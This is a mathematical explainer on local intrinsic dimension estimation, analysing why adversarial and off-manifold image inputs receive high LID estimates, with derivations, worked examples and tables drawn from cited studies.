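# What a high local intrinsic dimension estimate at a single input measures: extra dimensions, distance from the data manifold, or sparse neighbours

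## Local intrinsic dimension and how it is estimated from neighbours

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) measures how many directions data varies in around a chosen point. A program estimates it from the distances between that point and its nearest neighbours. The idea grew out of similarity search and data mining, where Houle (2015) worked out the theory at length in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) brought it to machine-learning security in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They found that inputs altered to fool an image classifier get markedly higher estimates than ordinary inputs, and proposed using the estimates to detect them. Other unusual inputs often get high estimates too, and people disagree about what a high estimate measures.

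### The data manifold and adversarial examples

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The dimension of this space is called the ambient dimension, D. Almost every point in the space looks like television static. Images of handwritten digits fill only a thin part of it, because they differ mainly in slant, stroke width and loop size. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) starts from the manifold hypothesis, which is that high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of lower dimension. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved, on which m coordinates are enough to describe any small patch, and m is the intrinsic dimension. A rolled-up sheet of paper in a room has m = 2 and D = 3.

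The support of a data distribution is the set of places where it puts probability. If the manifold hypothesis holds strictly, the support is the manifold (or a union of several, say one per digit), and a point even slightly off it has no probability immediately around it. If the data only lie near the manifold, the support is thicker than the surface. Dimension is a property of the support, not of the recorded points. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a single curve can always be drawn through a finite data set, which would make every data set one-dimensional. So any dimension computed from a sample is only an estimate of the dimension of the distribution's support.

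An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. With images, the change is often too small to see, although it may affect every pixel. Ma and colleagues picture each adversarial example as lying in an adversarial region, a connected set of inputs that all fool the classifier in a similar way. The region can be in pixel space or in the space of activations, the lists of numbers a neural network computes at its inner layers, and one can estimate LID in either.

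### Dimension from the growth of a ball

Take a point x and a ball of radius r around it. Doubling r doubles the length of a line inside the ball, quadruples the area of a plane and multiplies a solid volume by eight. In m dimensions volume grows as $r^m$, so the volumes of two balls are enough to recover m:

$$\frac{V_2}{V_1}=\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m=\frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

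Nobody can measure volume on an unknown surface, but one can count the data points inside each ball, and earlier versions of the idea did exactly that. Houle replaced the counts with probability. Let F(r) be the probability that a fresh draw from the data distribution lands within distance r of x. Compare the radius r with a slightly larger one, (1+ε)r, and let ε shrink. Wherever F(r) is positive and differentiable, l'Hôpital's rule gives

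$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{\ln F((1+\varepsilon)r)-\ln F(r)}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}=\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

The right-hand side is the growth rate at radius r, which is the slope of F on a plot with logarithmic axes. If $F(r)=c\,r^m$, then $F'(r)=c\,m\,r^{m-1}$ and the ratio equals m at every radius. The constant c, which depends on the overall density of the data, cancels.

The ratio can be written as F′(r) divided by F(r)/r. The numerator is the mass per unit of radius at the rim of the ball, and the denominator is the average mass per unit of radius between the centre and the rim. In a uniform disc, mass per unit of area is constant, but a thin ring's length is proportional to its radius, so the mass per unit of radius at the rim is exactly twice the average, which gives the disc's dimension of two. Anything that adds extra mass at the rim therefore raises the growth rate.

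LID itself is the value that the growth rate approaches as the ball shrinks to nothing:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

Houle proved that where this limit exists, F behaves at small radii like a power of r with LID as the exponent. Points spread uniformly over a manifold of dimension m, with x in its interior, give an exponent of m, which is why the limit is called a dimension. LID need not be a whole number. If data lie along a line and their density drops to zero at x in proportion to the square root of the distance from x, then F(r) grows as $r^{1.5}$ and LID is 1.5, even though the line is one-dimensional.

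### The estimate from k neighbours

In practice F is unknown, and the estimate has to come from a reference sample, using the distances $r_1\le r_2\le\dots\le r_k$ from x to its k nearest members. The distance $r_k$ is called the k-NN distance and is also written R. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, Levina and Bickel (2004) derived an estimate from such distances by treating the data as a Poisson process, the standard model of points scattered at random. In *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues derived the same form from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, where the formula is called the Hill estimator.

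The derivation is short. Assume that the power law holds exactly inside the ball, so that $F(r)/F(r_k)=(r/r_k)^m$. A neighbour's distance then has probability density $m\,r^{m-1}/r_k^m$, and the log-likelihood of all k distances is, apart from a term without m,

$$k\ln m+(m-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate:

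$$\hat m=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

If an input's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ratios to the largest distance are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and their logarithms are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. The mean of the logarithms is −0.592, and the dimension estimate is its negative inverse, about 1.7. Neighbours at 10, 20, 30 and 40 give the same estimate because it depends only on the ratios. Neighbours at 7, 8, 9 and 10 give about 5.8.

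The formula uses the neighbours' distances but not their coordinates, so the estimate would still be 5.8 if all four neighbours lay on a two-dimensional sheet. Binnie and colleagues note that estimators of this kind can return values above the ambient dimension. A high estimate always comes from neighbour distances that are bunched close to $r_k$, but we cannot tell from the estimate alone why they are bunched there.

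With so few neighbours, the choice of divisor matters. The k-th neighbour always contributes ln 1 = 0, and the version that Binnie and colleagues give divides by k−1 instead of k, which changes the 1.7 to 1.3. They add that dividing by k−2 removes the bias in large samples, which changes it to 0.8. Dividing by k gives an estimate 11% higher than dividing by k−2 at k = 20, and 2% higher at k = 100. Changing the divisor multiplies every estimate at a given k by the same factor, so it never alters which of two inputs scores higher, but it can matter when comparing numbers across papers.

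Sampling noise is a bigger problem. Amsaleg and colleagues show that for large samples the variance of the estimate is LID² divided by the number of distances, k, so the standard error is about 22% of the true value at k = 20 and 10% at k = 100. If the estimate from 20 neighbours is 10, their 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 7 to 18, and even this interval is rough because the sample is so small.

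### Limit, growth rate and reading

Papers use "LID" for the limit at zero radius, for the growth rate at some finite radius, and for the estimate from k neighbours, often called a reading below. Ma and colleagues stress that the limit is theoretical and that the formula only estimates it. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes the value at radius r from the limit, and reserves the name LID for the limit. The three are still easy to confuse because, under an exact power law, the limit and the growth rate are equal and the reading differs from them only by estimation error.

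The growth rate at a finite radius can differ from its limit as the radius shrinks to zero. Suppose data lie uniformly on a long flat strip two units wide, and x sits on its centre line. A disc centred on x with radius less than 1 fits inside the strip, so its mass grows as r² and the growth rate is 2. A larger disc extends past the sides and can gain mass only lengthwise, so the growth rate falls to 1.09 at radius 2 and 1.003 at radius 10. The limit is still 2, and would be 2 even if the strip were a thousand times narrower.

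With a k-NN distance of 10, the estimate at this x on the ribbon is about 1.08, which differs from both the limit of 2 and the growth rate of 1.003, though all three values are correct. Integration by parts shows that, as the number of neighbours inside a fixed radius R grows, the mean of $\ln(r_k/r_i)$ converges to the average of 1/(growth rate) over the neighbours' distances. The estimate is the reciprocal of that mean, so it converges to a harmonic mean of the growth rates from the centre out to R.

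Someone who regards the ribbon as a slightly noisy line could reasonably say that the right answer is 1 and that the limit is misleading. If noise spreads real data even slightly in every direction, with a smooth density, the limit is D at every point of the support. The intrinsic dimension m then appears only at radii well above the noise and well below the scale on which the manifold bends. Most users therefore want LID to give the growth rate in this middle range of radii, and whether it does depends on where the neighbours are.

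The neighbours are often rather far from the input, which can bias the estimate. Amsaleg and colleagues tested it on synthetic data of known dimension. For a flat 20-dimensional sample, the estimate averaged 12.4 with 1,000 points and 14.5 with 10,000. A likely cause is that even the nearest points in 20 dimensions are distant, so the ball reaches past the edge of the data and gains less mass than it should. Curvature can't be the cause, because the sample is flat. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux also find that underestimation grows with the intrinsic dimension. On curved surfaces, the estimate tends to be too high. For a two-dimensional sheet rolled into a spiral, it was 2.49 with 1,000 points, but fell to 1.96 with 10,000 points, when the neighbours were closer.

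Using fewer neighbours keeps the ball around the input small but makes the estimate noisier, and only a larger sample can reduce both the ball's size and the noise. To save computation, Ma and colleagues drew the neighbours from random batches of the data, in some experiments taking the 20 nearest points from a batch of 100. A fifth of the batch is a large share for an estimate meant to be local, and they acknowledge that the batch must be large enough for the neighbours to stay near the input.

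The three quantities differ most at a point off the support. Houle's definition takes a limit as r goes to zero, so it requires F(r) to be positive at every small radius. If all the probability lies on the data manifold and x is at a distance h from it, a ball around x of radius less than h contains no mass. F(r) and F′(r) are then both zero, and the growth rate is 0/0. LID at x is therefore undefined, rather than zero, infinite or equal to D. The growth rate exists only at radii greater than h, where the ball reaches the data. The k-neighbour formula still returns a number for any input unless all k distances are equal, but at x that number cannot be an estimate of LID.

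LID estimates vary considerably even among ordinary inputs. For 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, using 1,000 neighbours each, Amsaleg and colleagues found a mean estimate of about 6.3 and a standard deviation of 2.7, against an ambient dimension of 784. They also examined seven points in a much larger collection of image descriptors, and those with high estimates had neighbour distances that marked them as outliers of some sort. Anderberg and colleagues also cite evidence that outliers tend to have high LID.

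A high estimate at an unusual input has three possible explanations. The region around the input may extend in more directions than the data manifold does, which is how Ma and colleagues interpret adversarial regions. Or the input may lie a distance h off the manifold, so that every neighbour is at least h away and the distances to them are similar. Or the data near the input may be sparse and uneven, so that most of the points in a ball around it lie near the ball's surface.

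## The claim that unusual inputs lie in regions with more dimensions

Ma and colleagues support the first explanation, extra dimensions, with an argument about adversarial examples that they offer as an initial intuition and not as a proof. Part of it concerns the true LID of an adversarial example, and part concerns the neighbours that enter the estimate. Let x be an ordinary image on a data manifold S of dimension m, and let x′ be its adversarial version. The argument goes:

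1. An attack may alter every coordinate of x, so it has D directions available, usually far more than m.
2. The result, x′, very probably lies off S, although close to it.
3. The LID of x is the dimension of S. The LID of x′ is the dimension of the adversarial region around it, which is much higher.
4. The neighbours of x′ come from more than one manifold. If they came mostly from S, x′ would probably not fool the classifier.
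5. Together these neighbours span many more dimensions than any single manifold does, so the estimate at x′ is high.

The premise about coordinates is true of most attacks, but it matters little. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) notes that attacks also succeed when they alter only some of the pixels. The detector built by Ma and colleagues reached an AUC of at least 92% even against an attack that alters pixels two at a time. (AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial input above a random non-adversarial one, so 50% is chance.) The number of altered coordinates is also not a dimension, because x′ is a single point, joined to x by one straight line, however many pixels the attack changes.

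The adversarial input x′ almost certainly lies off S. A random vector in D dimensions has on average a fraction m/D of its squared length along an m-dimensional surface. With m = 10 and D = 784, that is 1.3%, so nearly all of a random displacement points away from the surface. Adversarial directions are not random, but an attack that ignores S does nothing to keep x′ on it. The resulting distance h from x′ to S can raise the estimate without any extra dimensions.

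### The distribution behind the LID of x′

The LID of x′ under the data distribution is undefined if x′ is off the support, so x′ can then have a high LID only under some other distribution, such as one over the adversarial region. A classifier's output scores change continuously with its input, so if it misclassifies x′ by any margin, it also misclassifies every input in some small ball around x′. The ball is D-dimensional, so points spread evenly over it would give x′ an LID of D.

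But the same is true of x, because a classifier that labels x correctly by any margin also labels every point in a small D-dimensional ball around x correctly. The theoretical gap between x and x′ appears only because Ma and colleagues use the data distribution for x and the classifier's decision region for x′.

Another option is the distribution of outputs from running an attack on the whole data set. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel up or down by a fixed amount ε, whichever increases the classifier's loss (its measure of error). On a patch of S where each pixel's shift has the same direction for every image, the attack adds the same vector to every image. The patch moves without changing shape, so the adversarial images also form an m-dimensional set.

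More generally, a map that multiplies distances by at most a fixed factor cannot raise dimension. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, cite a proof of this by Schulte and Rügamer for neural networks. An attack that adds fresh random noise to each image could produce more dimensions, but they would come from the noise. When LID is defined on the same basis for x and x′, it is the same for both, at D if one uses decision regions and typically m if one uses the data and the attack's outputs.

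### Only ordinary images serve as neighbours

Ma and colleagues estimate local intrinsic dimension without sampling the adversarial region. They take a batch of ordinary images, make an adversarial and a noisy copy of each, and measure the distances from every image, altered or not, to its k nearest neighbours in the ordinary batch. Adversarial images never serve as neighbours, either when the detector is learning or when it is in use, so the dimension of the adversarial region cannot affect the estimate through sampled points.

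In pixel space, the estimate at x′ depends only on where x′ is and which ordinary images are in the batch. Replacing the classifier with one that labels x′ correctly would not change the estimate. At an inner layer, the classifier computes the coordinates and so affects the distances, but the neighbours are still the activations of ordinary images.

The argument can still hold despite this objection if the ordinary neighbours of x′ come from several manifolds. Ma and colleagues expect this because x′ would be unlikely to be adversarial if its neighbours came mostly from S. That would be right for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by its neighbours' labels. They also cite a theorem by Amsaleg and colleagues that the perturbation needed to change an input's nearest neighbour shrinks to zero, but only in the limit where LID and sample size both go to infinity.

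A neural network can misclassify x′ even when its neighbours in pixel space all belong to the correct class. Tramèr and colleagues found that the average MNIST digit was 1.64 from a network's decision boundary in an adversarial direction. The boundary of a simpler model was about 4 away along the line towards the nearest digit of another class, and that digit is further still. A perturbation just large enough to fool the network therefore moves a typical digit less than half of the way to the nearest digit of another class. It is more plausible that x′ has neighbours from the wrong class at layers near the output, where its activations have to resemble those of that class.

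The small batches that Ma and colleagues used are another problem. MNIST has ten classes, so a batch of 100 holds about ten images of each, and at least ten of an image's 20 neighbours must come from other classes, whether the image is ordinary or adversarial. If each digit has its own manifold, every input in the experiment has neighbours from several manifolds.

### Growth is not span

Even if the neighbours of x′ do come from more manifolds than those of x, and therefore span more dimensions, as the argument claims, the estimate may not reflect this. It measures the growth rate, which can be quite different from the number of dimensions that the neighbours span.

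Let the data come from several manifolds, with a share $w_i$ of the data on the i-th. Write $F_i(r)$ for the probability that a point from that manifold is within r of the input, and $g_i(r)$ for its growth rate. Then $F=\sum_i w_iF_i$, and since $rF_i'=g_iF_i$, the overall growth rate is

$$\frac{rF'(r)}{F(r)}=\frac{\sum_i w_iF_i(r)\,g_i(r)}{\sum_i w_iF_i(r)}$$

Where several manifolds meet at the input, the growth rate of the probability in a ball around it is an average of the manifolds' separate growth rates, weighted by each manifold's share of that probability. It therefore cannot exceed the largest of those rates. If two m-dimensional planes cross at the input, both rates are m, so LID is m. For example, two flat sheets in four-dimensional space can meet at a single point, where they span four dimensions but LID is 2. Ten mutually perpendicular lines through one point span ten dimensions,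 but LID there is 1.

With unequal dimensions, the answer depends on the radius. Let a line pass through a solid three-dimensional cloud, with $F(r)$ proportional to $r+r^3$ around a point on the line. The growth rate is

$$\frac{r+3r^3}{r+r^3}$$

which is 2.98 at radius 10, 2 at radius 1 and 1.02 at radius 0.1. In the limit it is 1. The smaller dimension always wins in the limit, because $r^3$ shrinks faster than r and the cloud's share of the ball vanishes.

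The same upper limit applies to the estimate from many neighbours, since it is a harmonic mean of growth rates. If the estimate at x′ is well above the dimension of every nearby manifold, and sampling noise is not the cause, then the growth rate on at least one of those manifolds must exceed that manifold's dimension, which adding more manifolds through x′ cannot bring about.

A second manifold at some distance from the input can raise the estimate. Take two parallel lines one unit apart, with equally dense data on both and the input on one of them. Below radius 1, the ball contains only the nearer line, and the growth rate is 1. Above radius 1, the growth rate is $r/\sqrt{r^2-1}$, which is 2.40 at radius 1.1 and falls to 1.15 at radius 2. The estimate from many neighbours peaks at about 1.5, when the k-NN distance is about 1.4. The gap between the lines causes this increase. If the second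 line instead crosses the first at the input, the growth rate is 1 at every radius, even though the two lines still span a plane.

Local principal component analysis (local PCA) does measure span. It finds perpendicular axes along which the neighbours spread, and counts those along which the neighbours' variance exceeds a threshold, commonly 5% of the largest variance. For the two sheets that meet at a point at right angles, it gives 4. For two crossing lines, it gives 2 if they cross at more than about 25° and 1 otherwise.

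Local PCA and the maximum-likelihood formula also differ on curved data. *Manifold Dimension Estimation via Local Graph Structure* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) reports estimates for a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space. With 500 points, local PCA averaged 2.75 and the maximum-likelihood formula 1.09. The neighbourhoods were long enough to wind through all three dimensions, which raised the local PCA estimate, but the number of points still grew roughly in proportion to radius, which kept the maximum-likelihood estimate near 1. With 2,000 points the neighbourhoods were shorter, and the two methods gave 1.00 and 1.02. The paper attributes overestimates like the one from local PCA to the comparison of variances. The last step of the argument by Ma and colleagues would therefore be a reasonable prediction about local PCA, but it does not follow for LID.

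### Data that really do have more dimensions

The estimate does rise with dimension if the input is on the support and the reference data vary in the extra directions around it. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux sampled 2,000 points evenly from spheres of dimension 5, 10 and 20, and the maximum-likelihood estimates averaged 4.9, 8.9 and 15.1. The estimate for the highest dimension was much too low, but the order was right. That order depended on even sampling, since the estimates for the 10-dimensional and 20-dimensional spheres both averaged 5.7 when the density was strongly skewed.

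A single data set can also contain strata, which are parts of different dimension. In the example of the line and the cloud, an input on the line outside the cloud has an LID of 1. An input inside the cloud but away from the line has an LID of 3, so a high estimate there correctly reflects extra directions. For an input on the line inside the cloud, an estimate near 3 is right for large neighbourhoods, even though the limit as the neighbourhood shrinks is 1.

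It is less clear how well estimates separate strata in practice. Huntsman (2026), in *Peel Neighborhoods*, sampled a shape made of a circle, a disc and a solid ball, and estimated the dimension at each point from the angles between neighbours. Although this is not an LID estimate, its neighbourhoods can also contain more than one stratum. With ordinary k-nearest neighbourhoods, the estimates were slightly too high, and their rank correlation with the true local dimension was only 0.308. Because the true dimension takes only three values, ties keep the correlation below 1 even when the ordering is perfect, so 0.308 is a better result than it looks. Another kind of neighbourhood, which Huntsman describes as very accurate, also scored 0.308.

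### Noise as dimension at small scales

Noise in every coordinate gives data real extra dimensions at small scales. Suppose each data point is a point on a flat m-dimensional manifold plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the D coordinates. The growth rate then falls from D at small radii to m at large ones.

How large a radius it takes to reach m depends on D. Two noisy points differ by noise in the D − m directions perpendicular to the manifold, with a variance of 2σ² in each, so their typical separation in those directions is

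$$\sigma\sqrt{2(D-m)}$$

With D = 784, m = 10 and noise of 0.01 per pixel, this is 0.39, or 39 times the noise in a single pixel. The estimate falls to m only when neighbour distances are well above 0.39.

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested the effect on 18 shapes of known dimension. They drew 100 samples of 500 points and 100 of 2,000 from each shape, with and without Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every coordinate. For each sample, they chose the number of neighbours by looking for a range where the estimates were stable. The noise was substantial, since the spheres had radius 1 and, by the formula above, it separates points on the five-dimensional sphere by about 0.32. The table gives their average maximum-likelihood estimates for five of the shapes.

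| Shape | m | D | Clean, 500 points | Clean, 2,000 points | Noisy, 500 points | Noisy, 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 1 | 3 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.67 | 1.88 |
| Cylinder | 2 | 4 | 1.91 | 1.97 | 2.68 | 3.46 |
| Sphere | 5 | 10 | 4.78 | 4.92 | 5.59 | 6.22 |
| Sphere | 10 | 20 | 8.25 | 8.89 | 9.67 | 10.98 |
| Sphere | 20 | 40 | 13.54 | 15.12 | 16.37 | 19.00 |

More data increased the inflation here, although they usually help. With 2,000 points the neighbours are closer, so more of their distances fall in the range where the data vary in all D directions. The apparent improvement to 19.00 for the 20-dimensional sphere comes from two errors that cancel: noise raises the estimate, and the usual underestimation in high dimensions lowers it. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux also regard such apparent gains as artefacts.

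They also tried an estimator that uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point, which is the smallest scale available. With 2,000 noisy points, it gave 3.01 for the helix and 4.00 for the cylinder, which are the ambient dimensions. These estimates correctly describe the data at that scale, but they are wrong as estimates of the manifold's dimension.

In a separate experiment, they gradually increased the noise on a five-dimensional sphere, and the estimates from all eight methods rose. The rise was faster on a smaller sphere, which they attribute to its higher curvature. The effect is simpler to explain for the maximum-likelihood formula, because it uses only ratios of distances, so a smaller sphere with the same noise is equivalent to the original sphere with more noise.

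If noise affects the shortest distances most, ignoring them should reduce the error, and Huang and colleagues found that it does. They tested an estimator that combines the distances and angles of neighbours, using 24 manifolds with noise equal to 40% of the typical spacing between neighbours. The mean error was 27.7% when the distance part relied on the nearest neighbour, and 17.6% when it used the ratio between the distance to the k-th neighbour and the distance to the neighbour halfway down the list of k.

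Noise in the reference data raises the estimates of ordinary inputs too, so it cannot explain why an adversarial example has a higher estimate than ordinary inputs, unless the data are noisier near that example. Noise added only to the tested input moves that input off the manifold without adding a dimension to the reference data, so any rise in the estimate is due to the input's distance from the manifold.

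### Direct measurements of adversarial regions

Several groups have measured the dimension of adversarial regions without using LID. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many orthogonal perturbations of a single image fool a classifier. They start from a linear approximation in which a perturbation r raises the loss by about g·r, where g is the gradient of the loss. Suppose the classifier fails once the loss rises by γ, and perturbations can have length at most ε. A step along the gradient can then fool the classifier with a fraction α = γ/(ε‖g‖) of the permitted length.

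Every other successful perturbation must make at least the same progress along the gradient. For k perpendicular unit vectors, the squares of their components along g/‖g‖ add up to at most 1. If each component is at least α, then kα² ≤ 1, and so

$$k\le\frac{1}{\alpha^2}=\left(\frac{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

The number k of orthogonal adversarial directions is limited by the squared ratio of the permitted step length to the length that a direct step along the gradient needs. Tramèr and colleagues prove that tilting all k vectors equally towards the gradient reaches this limit, rounded down and capped at the input dimension D. If a direct step needs a fifth of the permitted length, there are 25 such directions, provided D is at least 25.

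They applied the method to MNIST with perturbations of length up to 5. For a fully connected network, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions per image that fooled the network, and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of these directions also fooled a second network. Random perturbations of length 5 within the space that the directions spanned fooled the first network 99% of the time, so combinations of the directions nearly always worked too. For convolutional networks, the average was 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 also fooled a second network.

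*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) applied a similar count to Inception v3, a much larger image classifier. It searched for up to 100 perpendicular adversarial directions per image and found more than 50 for 30% of the 500 test images. In a version of the network trained on adversarial examples, about 80% of the images had no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient at the larger perturbation sizes, but most of the rest had at least 90.

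These counts are good evidence that adversarial regions are wide in many directions, but they are not LIDs, or even dimensions in the usual sense. Doubling ε, the permitted length of a perturbation, quadruples the bound on k until it reaches D, whereas the dimension of a region does not depend on ε. With a linear classifier, the region on the wrong side of the boundary is half of the space and has dimension D, but the count could still be 25, because it depends mainly on how close the boundary is compared with ε.

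Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured a larger set, all the inputs that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from images of random noise and adjusting each one until the network was confident enough. They then computed the participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_j)^2/\sum\lambda_j^2$, where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along perpendicular axes. The ratio equals D if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with D = 3,072, the ratio was about 3,060 for the confident set and about 10 for natural images of a class. An estimate from the two nearest neighbours gave at least 500 for the confident set and about 20 for natural images.

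The participation ratio measures span, and the starting images probably account for some of its size, since uniform noise already spreads almost equally along all 3,072 axes. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the values for a meaningless string of letters were indistinguishable from those for real captions. But the starting noise cannot be the whole explanation, because across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had confident sets of lower dimension.

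The two-nearest-neighbour figure is more like LID, because it also uses the growth of neighbour distances. But it takes its neighbours from the confident set, whereas the k-neighbour estimate at an adversarial example takes them from ordinary images. Salvatore and colleagues note that standard networks are often at least 95% confident about ordinary photographs, so many of these lie in the same high-dimensional confident sets as adversarial examples.

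## How distance from the data manifold raises the estimate

An input can get a high estimate even if its neighbours vary in no extra directions. Suppose an input and its four nearest neighbours lie on a flat sheet, with the neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the input. The estimate is 1.7, as in the first worked example. If the input moves 4 units straight up from the sheet, the distances become 4.12, 4.47, 5 and 5.66, and the estimate rises to 5.9. At a height of 10, the distances are 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 and 10.77, and the estimate is 25.8. The neighbours have not moved, but the height adds the same amount to every squared distance, which brings the ratios between the distances closer to 1 and raises the estimate.

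### The growth rate above a flat manifold

Let the data lie evenly on a flat m-dimensional plane, with an input x at height h above it. A point on the plane at distance s from the spot directly below x is at distance $\sqrt{h^2+s^2}$ from x. A ball of radius r around x therefore misses the plane if r is less than h, and otherwise cuts it in an m-dimensional ball of radius $\sqrt{r^2-h^2}$. The probability inside is

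$$F(r)=c\,(r^2-h^2)^{m/2}\quad\text{for } r\ge h,\qquad F(r)=0\quad\text{for } r<h$$

Differentiating gives $F'(r)=c\,m\,r\,(r^2-h^2)^{m/2-1}$, so the growth rate at the k-NN distance R is

$$\frac{R\,F'(R)}{F(R)}=\frac{m}{1-(h/R)^2}=m\left(1+\frac{h^2}{s^2}\right)$$

where $s^2=R^2-h^2$, so s is the radius of the neighbourhood measured along the plane. On the plane, h is zero and the growth rate is m. At a height equal to s it is 2m. As r falls towards h, the growth rate rises without bound instead of approaching a limit.

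The ambient dimension D does not appear in the formula, so an input one unit above a sheet gets the same estimate in 3 dimensions as in 3,072, whichever perpendicular direction it moved in. The input also has the same k nearest neighbours as the point directly below it on the sheet, so the two estimates differ only because of h.

Whether an input counts as close to the manifold therefore depends on s. At h = 0.1s, the growth rate rises by only 1%. Tramèr and colleagues put the average distance from an MNIST digit to a network's decision boundary at 1.64. If a perturbation of that length is perpendicular to the manifold, it raises the growth rate by 67% when s is 2, 17% when s is 4 and 4% when s is 8.

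### The estimate from many neighbours

With many neighbours, the average of $\ln(R/r)$, whose reciprocal is the estimate, approaches the integral of $F(r)/(r\,F(R))$ from h to R. Substituting $t=(r^2-h^2)/s^2$ then gives

$$\hat m\;\to\;\frac{2}{\displaystyle\int_0^1\frac{t^{m/2}}{t+a}\,dt},\qquad a=\frac{h^2}{R^2-h^2}=\frac{h^2}{s^2}$$

If $a = 0$, the integral is $2/m$ and the estimate is $m$. For $m = 2$, the integral is $1-a\ln(1+1/a)$. The table gives growth rates and large-sample estimates for manifolds of dimension 2 and 10.

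| h/R | h/s | Growth rate, m = 2 | Estimate, m = 2 | Growth rate, m = 10 | Estimate, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 13.3 | 14.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 10.5 | 19.7 | 52.6 | 61.4 |
| 0.99 | 7.02 | 100.5 | 199.7 | 502.5 | 601.3 |

The estimate is higher than the growth rate at R because it also averages over smaller radii, where the growth rate is higher. Once the height h is several times s, the estimate is close to $(m+2)h^2/s^2$, so doubling h roughly quadruples it. An input above a sheet can get an estimate of 200 even in three-dimensional space.

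The table also shows why a single estimate cannot distinguish height above the manifold from dimension. With enough neighbours, an estimate of about 20 can come from an input on a 20-dimensional manifold, one above a 10-dimensional manifold with h/R = 0.67, or one above a 2-dimensional sheet with h/R = 0.9.

### More data makes the estimate higher

With an even sample of n points, the number of points within s of the spot below x is proportional to $n s^m$. Keeping k fixed therefore makes s shrink as $n^{-1/m}$, while h stays the same, so

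$$\frac{h^2}{s^2}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{2/m}$$

and the estimate rises without bound as n grows. Suppose s starts out equal to h. For m = 2, the estimate is 6.5 at first, 43 with ten times as much data and 403 with a hundred times as much. For m = 10, it rises more slowly, from 22 to 29 and then 40. Dividing k by ten has the same effect as multiplying n by ten, apart from making the estimate noisier.

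Repeating the estimate with larger and larger samples may therefore show whether a high value comes from extra dimensions or from distance from the manifold. The estimate should settle at a finite value if the point is on the support and keep rising if it is not. A small rise is only weak evidence that the point is off the support, because estimates on high-dimensional manifolds start too low and also rise with more data, as they did for Amsaleg and colleagues' flat 20-dimensional sample.

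The small batches that Ma and colleagues used reduce the effect of height on the estimate. If m = 10, taking the 20 nearest points from a batch of 100 instead of from 60,000 points makes s about 1.9 times larger, and so makes $h^2/s^2$ about 3.6 times smaller.

### Curved manifolds

For a curved manifold, the relation between R, h and s needs a correction. Kerber and Razanaparany (2026), in *Topological Inference for degree-Čech complexes*, give one in terms of the manifold's reach, τ. The reach is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold, and for a sphere it equals the radius. If z is the manifold point nearest to x, they prove that all manifold points within R of x lie within

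$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2-h^2}{1-h/\tau}}$$

of z, as long as h < R < τ. For a flat manifold τ is infinite, and the expression reduces to s.

A sphere of radius τ shows the effect exactly. If x is inside the sphere at distance h from its surface, a surface point at straight-line distance s from z is at distance R from x, where $R^2=h^2+s^2(1-h/\tau)$. If x is outside, the minus sign becomes a plus. The area of a spherical cap is exactly πs², so on a two-dimensional sphere the growth rate is

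$$2\left(1+\frac{h^2}{s^2(1\mp h/\tau)}\right)$$

with the minus sign for an input inside. With h = s = 1 and τ = 2, this gives 6 inside the sphere and 3.3 outside, compared with 4 above a flat sheet. At the centre every surface point is equally far away, and the estimate breaks down altogether. For a given height and set of neighbours, an input on the hollow side of a curved surface therefore gets a higher estimate than one on the bulging side.

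On less regular surfaces there is no exact formula, but gentle curvature cannot change the probability in a ball very much. Kerber and Razanaparany's bounds imply that, on a two-dimensional surface, the area within one tenth of the surface's reach from a given point is at most 0.25% smaller or 25% larger than on a flat sheet.

### Noise in the reference data

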